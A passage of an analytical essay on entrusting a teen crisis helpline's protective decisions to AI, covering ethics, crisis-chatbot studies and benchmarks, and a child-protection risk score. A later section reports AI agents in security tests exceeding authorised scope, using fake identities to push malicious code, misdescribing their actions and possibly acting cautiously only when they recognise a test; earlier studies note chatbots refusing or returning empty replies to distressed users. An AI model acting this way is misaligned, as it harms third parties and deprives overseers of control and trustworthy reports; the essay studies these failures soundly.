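Even if her argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the assistant will protect the girl less well. A zombie counsellor by definition behaves exactly like a real one, so she would ask about the hamster and ring the phone when a real one would. The argument does give us a reason not to hold an algorithm responsible, and therefore a reason to make sure that a person is responsible.

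Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, objects to the whole project of building ethics into machines. He draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, for whom a moral problem belongs to a particular person and can't be solved for her by someone else, as a puzzle could. The force of what someone says about a moral problem also depends partly on the life she has led. This matters more for the conversation than for the alarm, because the assistant can wake a volunteer without having lived through anything. If the volunteer tells the girl that she once wanted to die and is now glad to be alive, the girl hears it from someone who knows. The assistant would be lying if it said the same thing.

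### Lethal and irreversible decisions

The Catholic Church is stricter about some decisions. In a passage about war in *Magnifica Humanitas* (paragraph 198), Pope Leo XIV writes that moral judgement isn't reducible to calculation, because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. He concludes that it is not permissible "to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), a briefing by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops, applies this to weapons that find and kill people without human intervention. Leo also worries that war becomes easier to start when technology lets people attack without seeing a human face.

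Paragraph 198 is about war, but its phrase "otherwise irreversible" could also apply to the helpline. If the assistant rings the worker's phone, she can go back to sleep afterwards, but a decision not to ring it may be impossible to undo. By letting the assistant decide which messages need a person, the helpline would therefore leave some potentially irreversible decisions to a machine.

If we read the paragraph as forbidding this, it forbids too much. A defibrillator in a railway station analyses a patient's heartbeat and advises bystanders whether to give a shock, and some models give the shock themselves. If the device wrongly finds that no shock is needed, the patient may die. Few people would conclude that stations should remove these devices and leave the decision to someone with a conscience. The paragraph makes more sense as a rule about deliberately doing something irreversible to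 a person, such as killing them.

The encyclical's argument also needs the premise that every decision with irreversible results requires moral judgement at the moment of decision. Even if moral judgement involves conscience, this doesn't follow. The engineers who designed the defibrillator, and the doctors who advised them, could do the moral thinking beforehand. This works less well for the helpline because its designers would have to foresee too many situations.

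The bishops' briefing also describes the requirements in paragraph 200: someone must always be accountable, with a clear chain of responsibility, and lethal force must stay under self-aware, responsible human control. A chain of responsibility suits the helpline well. The helpline could name, for example, the person who sets the threshold for an alarm and the person who reviews missed cases.

### Designs that act on moral reasons

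Some researchers are trying to build machines that respond to moral reasons without human motives. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a simulated robot that must carry a package across a narrow bridge. People sometimes stand on the bridge, and the robot could knock them into the river. Sometimes people fall in without being pushed and will drown unless the robot rescues them.

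Reinforcement learning normally trains such a robot by rewarding some outcomes and penalising others. Developers could give it points for deliveries and rescues and take points away for pushing people in, but then the sizes of the numbers would decide how it resolved conflicts. Dargasz adds a separate module that draws obligations from facts:

Someone is in the water → rescue them

Someone is on the bridge → don't push them in

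The robot can also learn which obligation takes priority when it can't fulfil both. At first it may not have a rule that treats a drowning person as a reason to act, so it continues its delivery. A "moral judge", which could be a group of people with a stake in how the robot behaves, then tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds the rule. Other parts of the system make it keep to its obligations, for instance by blocking any movement that would push someone off the bridge. In early tests, the prototype learned such reasons from feedback and acted on them.

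Dargasz notes that trustworthiness usually requires competence and a consistent willingness to act well, with some motive behind them. Robots don't have motives in the human sense, so she proposes to drop the motive requirement. The robot is "willing" because its design doesn't let it ignore an obligation it has recognised. Purves and his co-authors would say that it still doesn't act for the right reasons. But it at least differs from their sociopath, since it changes course because someone is drowning.

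The helpline could combine this design with a language model that reads the messages. A separate module would give "the caller may be in danger" priority over "the caller has asked for secrecy", and the caller could not reverse that order by begging. The system would also record the reasons for each decision, so the manager could correct them.

But the design leaves the hardest part to the language model. Dargasz's robot starts from the fact that somebody is in the water. At the helpline, the model has to infer the danger from a remark about a hamster, and even perfect priorities won't help if nothing triggers them. Fixed priorities can also be too crude. A robot that always puts rescue first might push one person into the water to attempt a rescue that will almost certainly fail. Dargasz acknowledges that her framework neglects consequences and their probabilities.

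### The failings of human guardians

Arguments against delegation often compare machines with people at their best. According to *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, Ronald Arkin, who works on robots for the military, asks only that autonomous weapons behave better than the average human soldier. He bases his view of soldiers mainly on a 2006 study by the US Army's medical command during the Iraq War. The paper calls both the number of war crimes that troops admitted to and the number they saw but didn't report "staggering". It also says that many troops didn't know what counted as a war crime.

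This is good evidence that soldiers often behave badly, but not that anyone can build a robot that behaves better. War is also an unusually bad environment for moral judgement, and a trained helpline volunteer will probably do better than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier. But she gets tired at four in the morning, and she may dislike some callers or be friends with a caller's father. The fair comparison for the assistant is with her on an ordinary night, or with no one at all if the helpline can't find anyone to stay awake.

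### A worked example

Suppose a machine catches 99% of familiar emergencies and 60% of unfamiliar ones, while a human worker catches 95% and 85%. These are invented figures, chosen to show how the comparison works. Let u be the share of emergencies that are unfamiliar. The machine then catches this share of all emergencies:

0.99(1 − u) + 0.60u = 0.99 − 0.39u

The worker catches:

0.95(1 − u) + 0.85u = 0.95 − 0.10u

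She catches more than the machine if 0.29u is greater than 0.04, which means that u has to be above 0.04/0.29, or about 14%. For every 1,000 emergencies, the results look like this:

| Share of emergencies that are unfamiliar | Machine catches | Human catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 990 | 950 |
| 10% | 951 | 940 |
| 20% | 912 | 930 |
| 30% | 873 | 920 |

The manager therefore needs to know how often emergencies are unfamiliar, which an ordinary test may not show. If only 5% of the emergencies in her test are unfamiliar, the machine will score about 97% and the worker about 94.5%. She might install the machine for that reason and then do worse than before, because 20% of real emergencies are unfamiliar. The share of unfamiliar emergencies can also grow after the test, for instance when teenagers start using a new drug or new slang.

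Understanding matters in this example because it affects the machine's 60% score on unfamiliar emergencies. A system that understands why giving away a pet can be a warning sign has a better chance of catching an emergency in a message about a guitar, or about something nobody has thought of. If better understanding raised that score to 80%, the worker would catch more emergencies than the machine only if over 44% of them were unfamiliar. If it raised the score above 85%, she would never catch more than the machine.

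The formula has no term for human nature, conscience or care. They can affect the result only by changing how many emergencies each side catches. Someone who agrees with Smith could say that a machine that doesn't care will never get from 60% to 85%, which would be a disagreement about what such machines can do. Anyone who thinks we should prefer the worker even if the machine catches more needs a reason that isn't in the formula.

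### What the sum leaves out

The example leaves out false alarms. A machine that rang the phone for every message would catch every emergency but be useless, so the figures are a fair comparison only if the machine and the worker raise about the same number of alarms.

It also treats the two as rivals, though the helpline could use both when the worker is awake. Suppose 20% of emergencies are unfamiliar and the helpline acts if either detects a problem. Alone, the worker would miss 70 emergencies in 1,000 and the machine 88. If their mistakes are independent within each kind of emergency, familiar and unfamiliar, both will miss about 12. If their mistakes overlap as much as possible within each kind, both will miss 38. The overlap could be large if the worker has learned to follow the machine's labels, or if the developers trained the machine on records of what earlier workers noticed.

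Copies of the same model share blind spots too. A girl whose message one helpline volunteer misunderstands may write again the next night and reach someone who understands her. But if every helpline uses the same model, she may get the same response wherever she writes.

The sum leaves out who will answer for the emergencies the helpline misses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains that philosophers usually describe responsibility in terms of people whose actions have direct, well-defined consequences, and that technology complicates this. If a volunteer ignores a message, it is fairly clear where an inquiry should start. If the assistant misses it, the cause might be the training data, the threshold the manager chose or last week's software update, and each person involved can blame someone else. A machine that catches slightly more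 emergencies might be worse overall if nobody has to find out why it missed the others.

The total also leaves out what the helpline owes each caller. When 10% of emergencies are unfamiliar, the assistant catches 36 more familiar ones per 1,000 emergencies than the worker and 25 fewer unfamiliar ones, a net gain of 11. Suppose the unfamiliar messages come mostly from teenagers whose families have recently arrived in the country and who write in a mixture of two languages. Using the assistant would then protect these teenagers less well while protecting others better. A utilitarian might accept this for the extra 11, but the families could reasonably object that the helpline owed their children the same care as everyone else's. The manager could avoid the trade-off by sending such messages straight to the worker, as long as the assistant can identify the ones it is likely to misread.

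## How AI systems have performed in protective roles

Researchers mostly test chatbots for crisis work on written scenarios rather than on people in danger, so their studies don't give catch rates like the invented ones for the helpline. The studies can still show how a chatbot goes wrong, which helps in fixing it. If the assistant tells the girl it was kind of her to give away her hamster, it may have misread her message, it may have registered the danger but responded badly, or its developers may have built it to do something other than protect her. Changing one thing and testing again can help tell these causes apart.

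| What went wrong | At the helpline | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The system misread the situation | It treats the hamster message as good news | Its reply improves once someone tells it that the writer may be suicidal |
| It read the situation correctly and responded badly | It notes that she may be suicidal, then wishes her a nice evening | Telling it about the danger changes little, but instructions or training about what to do help |
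| People gave it the wrong task | Its developers rewarded it for keeping teenagers chatting, and it does | It scores well on its own measure while callers come to harm |

A failure can have several of these causes. People can also respond badly either because they don't want to help or because they don't know how. A new volunteer, for example, may see the danger and want to help but freeze because nobody has taught her what to ask.

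### Chatbots and questions about suicide

The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* covers four studies that compared chatbots' handling of suicide risk with clinical standards. The chatbots did fairly well when the risk was very low or very high, and badly in between. In the most rigorous study, Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) took 30 questions that experts had sorted by risk and put each one 100 times to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, collecting 9,000 responses. GPT-4o mini and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and all three chatbots declined to answer the very-high-risk ones.

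Declining is right if the answer would help someone hurt themselves, but a person who gets only a refusal is still alone with the problem. The weakness in the middle is more worrying for the helpline, because the hamster message contains no alarming words and would probably fall there.

In another study in the review, chatbots assessed US veterans. The chatbots rated the most urgent cases lower than mental health professionals did, and the least urgent cases higher. GPT-4o recommended hospital care for every veteran, so any differences it detected between them did not affect that advice.

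McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, gave chatbots a test designed for people who do this work. It describes 24 situations involving someone who may be suicidal, and the person taking it rates how appropriate various replies would be. The score measures how far these ratings are from those of expert suicidologists, so a lower score is better. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* sets the results beside those of several groups of people:

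| Model | Score | Comparable human performance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7 | Better than trained mental health professionals |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45.7 | About the same as counsellors with a master's degree |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 | About the same as untrained school staff |

All three models tended to rate replies as more appropriate than the experts did. Claude's impressive score measures how well it judges replies that someone else wrote. The studies of potemkin understanding found that models can define a concept well but use it badly, so the helpline would also need to see the replies Claude writes itself.

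In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025), Jared Moore and colleagues examined how models respond when they act as therapists. The models, which included GPT-4o, expressed stigma towards people with certain mental health conditions and sometimes encouraged delusions. Larger and newer models did this too, and human therapists who answered the same messages did better. The researchers think sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, probably explains why models encouraged delusions. If so, a model might recognise a delusion and still agree with it, and making it better at recognising delusions wouldn't help.

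*AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a clearer example of a model that detects a danger and responds badly. In 2025, Judd and colleagues tested OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute, in multi-turn conversations. As users showed more signs of suicidal thoughts, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking. It must have detected the signs in some way, since its replies changed with them, but the change was in the wrong direction because clinicians try to keep people with suicidal thoughts talking.

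### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

All of these models are now old. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), published in October, tested 25 newer ones. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, they agreed on a checklist, weighted by importance, of what a good reply should do, such as recognising the crisis, calming it, and pointing the person to suitable help. Three language models then marked the replies. On a sample of 75 conversations, their marks agreed with the clinicians' about as well as the clinicians' marks agreed with each other.

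The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, earned 88.4% of the available weight, and the median model earned 71.4%. Replies that clinicians had written or revised earned 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the checklist, so this isn't a fair comparison between humans and models. Longer replies had more chances to satisfy items on the checklist. Muse Spark's median reply was 747 words long, more than twice the median for all the models, and a teenager in despair may not read that much. Adjusting for length moved Muse Spark from first place to seventh.

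Most models were good at avoiding harm. The median scores were 94.5% for harmlessness and 98.2% for not moralising, but only 46.0% for calming the crisis down. The researchers also looked at the conversations in which a model had met every item about recognising the crisis, and counted how often it then missed at least one item about getting help:

P(misses a step | recognises the crisis) = 12,824 / 36,337 ≈ 35.3%

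Even the best model missed a step in 15.9% of the crises it recognised. This is less serious than it sounds, because missing a step often meant giving incomplete or generic advice. In a sample of 200 such conversations, 94.5% offered some route to human help, though only 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service. In the remaining 5.5%, the model recognised the crisis but didn't direct the person to anyone.

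Llama 4 Maverick, which came last, seems to have had a different problem. It met only 20.2% of the items about recognising a crisis, and the researchers think it often didn't detect one. They are probably right, though the clinicians disagreed about whether a reply has to mention the person's distress or can show recognition of it in other ways.

One commercial system returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations, including 34.2% of those in which the user was becoming more agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. The researchers attribute this to a safety filter aimed at the wrong signal, so the fault may lie in the filter rather than in the model's understanding.

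Rein and colleagues then tested whether the models could tell what was missing from their replies. They showed 22 models a reply that had failed an item next to one that satisfied it, and asked which was the better message to send. In a separate version, they revealed the item and asked which reply satisfied it. For 85% of the weight the models had lost, they could identify the reply that met the clinicians' standard once they were told the standard, but hadn't chosen it as the better message. They couldn't tell the replies apart for only 4.1% of the lost weight. When the missing item was about getting help, the models argued in 39.4% of cases that it was right to leave it out.

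These results suggest that the models often use different standards from the clinicians' rather than simply overlooking things. But a model can detect a crisis line number in a reply without understanding why the person needs it that night, so the models may still have misjudged the situation. They may also have rejected the other reply because of how it was written. When the researchers used a satisfactory reply by another model instead, preference for the other reply rose from 10.4% to 34.0%.

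In *Risk and Refusal*, another October study, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether misreading was the problem. They gave eight mostly small models more than 3,000 social media posts collected for research on suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Each model replied under four conditions: with only the post, with labels describing what the post expressed, with a protocol from clinicians on how to respond, and with both. When the models had only the post, their most common fault was paying too little attention to what the writer had disclosed.

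The labels made the models more willing to engage but didn't reliably make their replies safer. Making the models less inclined to refuse had much the same effect. The protocol consistently reduced both refusals and risky replies. The models, like the new volunteer, seem mainly to have lacked knowledge of what to do. If they had merely failed to notice that the writers might be suicidal, the labels should have helped more.

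This isn't conclusive, because a label such as "self-harm" is a crude summary of what someone is going through. The protocol also told the models to acknowledge the person's distress and ask about immediate safety, which may have improved how they read the post as well as how they answered it. Still, the result suggests that a good protocol might help the helpline more than another program that labels messages as dangerous, and writing one is much cheaper than building a better model.

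### A risk score in child protection

In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that helps staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. When someone phones the county's hotline, the tool searches public records about the family and produces a score from 1 to 20. A call worker considers the score along with what the caller said, then decides with a supervisor whether to send an investigator.

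The tool estimates how likely it is that the authorities will take the child into care within two years. It doesn't understand the caller's story, and its designers didn't intend it to. Removal is related to danger but isn't the same thing. If nobody notices that a child is being hurt, nobody removes her, and she appears in the data as a child who could safely stay at home. Families who depend on public services also leave more records than families who pay for private ones. So the tool could predict removals very accurately and still be a poor guide to which children need protection. A better reading of the records wouldn't fix this, because the fault would lie in the task people gave the tool.

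Two studies compared the tool with the people using it. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a technical fault that caused the tool to display some wrong scores. Call workers were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, though they hadn't been told about the fault. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues estimated that the tool alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in how often a report led to an investigation. The workers' decisions reduced this to 9%.

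This is good evidence for keeping the workers, but weaker evidence that their being human made the difference, because they had information from the call that the tool lacked. The smaller disparity also doesn't prove that they protected children better, since that depends on which children were in danger. Finding out what the workers contribute beyond extra information would require comparing them with a system that also had the caller's account.

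### Systems that went beyond their authority

A protective system also has to stay within its limits. The helpline's assistant is allowed to ring the worker's phone, but the manager wouldn't want it to break into the girl's email to find out where she lives, even to save her. The most detailed recent evidence on whether AI systems stay within their limits comes from cybersecurity tests, in which the systems weren't protecting anyone.

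The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Its August 2026 *Incident Report* described an exercise in which AI agents, models that can act by themselves over many steps, had to find hidden information in a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, aimed at real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, of which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

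In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used invented identities to pressure one of its maintainers to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The people who set the task were partly to blame. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of their usual safety filters, and faulty instructions sometimes led an agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because AISI hadn't thought this necessary. But some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended. According to OpenAI, the instructions also listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits.

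The agents may have thought the whole internet was part of the exercise, but AISI says it can't be certain what they believed. Anthropic faced the same question after four other incidents, in which its models gained access to real organisations' systems during exercises that were supposed to be simulations. In July, it said the models had apparently misread their situation, because they kept writing that what they saw was simulated.

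Anthropic revised this in September, after the kind of investigation needed to tell whether a model misread its situation or had a bad aim. Its researchers went back to particular points in the record, edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw, and let it continue. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of the evidence, without the rest of the record, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system.

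So the model could read the evidence better than it did while pursuing its task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. People do it too, as when a driver who is late decides the light was still amber. This makes the causes in the table harder to separate, because the model did misread its situation, but its goal seems to have influenced the misreading.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, it went ahead significantly less often. Its mistake was therefore mainly about what it thought it was allowed to do, although it was reckless not to check.

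AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis of the AISI incident on 23 October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that models were less likely to attack if they recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once they had begun. Understanding what is at stake therefore seems to help if it comes early enough.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a clearer example of a model that understood a limit and ignored it. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes a fully simulated version of the exercise, which AISI ran before the model's release. Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes reasoned that a step was outside the permitted scope, then took it anyway because it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden,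 according to its reasoning. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and Astra may have suspected that the exercise wasn't real. AISI still counted this as a failure to follow instructions, and a better grasp of the instructions probably would not have helped.

OpenAI had reported from its own tests that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both results may be correct, since a model can improve on one set of tests and get worse on another.

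In late September, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes inaccurately described what it had done, and it tended to exceed its permissions without checking first.

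The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it is hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. The helpline would have the same difficulty. If the worker doesn't pick up, the assistant should ring again and perhaps try the manager, but it shouldn't message the girl's classmates. It needs more than persistence to tell which of these steps are acceptable.

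### Training bad behaviour away

OpenAI plans to keep working on the model underneath GPT-6.1 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will look for the cause of the problems and use further training to reward the right behaviour. An August 2026 study by Anthropic researchers gives some reason to think this can work.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in other models while largely preserving those models' general abilities. The systems' best methods significantly reduced all ten. The improvements carried over to a test that the systems hadn't used, to longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting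 from the ideas of experienced human researchers didn't improve the results.

If a fault in a model's aims can be measured, people may be able to reduce it without first making the model understand more. The helpline's developers could use such methods to make the assistant less inclined to tell teenagers what they want to hear. But the methods might reduce a failure without eliminating it, and the study covered only failures that public benchmarks could already measure. A person or a machine has to notice a failure before either can train it away, and before its incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

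Training might also remove the behaviour without changing whatever caused it. Transformer quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wasn't reassured when several kinds of misbehaviour that were common in GPT-5.6 almost disappeared from Astra's test results. He thought it looked like "whack-a-mole", with developers suppressing particular behaviours but not the underlying drives. Astra's behaviour in the AISI simulation partly supports his worry.

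It also isn't always clear that training explains an improvement. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, but that AISI can't rule out that newer models behave cautiously because they recognise a test. A helpline that tests its assistant with fake messages would have the same problem if the messages didn't look real, so it would do better to also review how the assistant handled real conversations.

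### What better understanding would fix

An assistant with good aims still won't ask about the hamster if it sees nothing odd in the message. But once a system can follow a situation, understanding more makes it better at whatever it is trying to do. A model that understood people less well couldn't have kept up several false identities. So for capable systems, good aims and respect for limits matter at least as much as comprehension, and comprehension tests alone won't show whether a system has them.

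These cases can't show which kind of failure is more common. AISI discovered its incident because an agent's actions set off a security alert. If the assistant misreads a message about a hamster, there is no alert, and the helpline may never find out. Misreadings could therefore be far more common than the published incidents suggest.

The cases also can't show that the systems failed because they lack a human essence. To test that, researchers would have to compare people and machines with the same information, training and aims, and none of these studies did. Human con artists also invent identities, so sharing human nature with their victims doesn't stop them from deceiving them. The clinicians' protocol made small models' replies safer without making the models more human.

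Moore and his colleagues argue that a therapeutic alliance, the working bond between therapist and client, requires human characteristics such as an identity and having something at stake. Their tests of stigma and delusions don't establish this, because a later model could pass all of them and still have nothing at stake. Finding out whether clients need a therapist with something at stake would take a study of how people in treatment fare.
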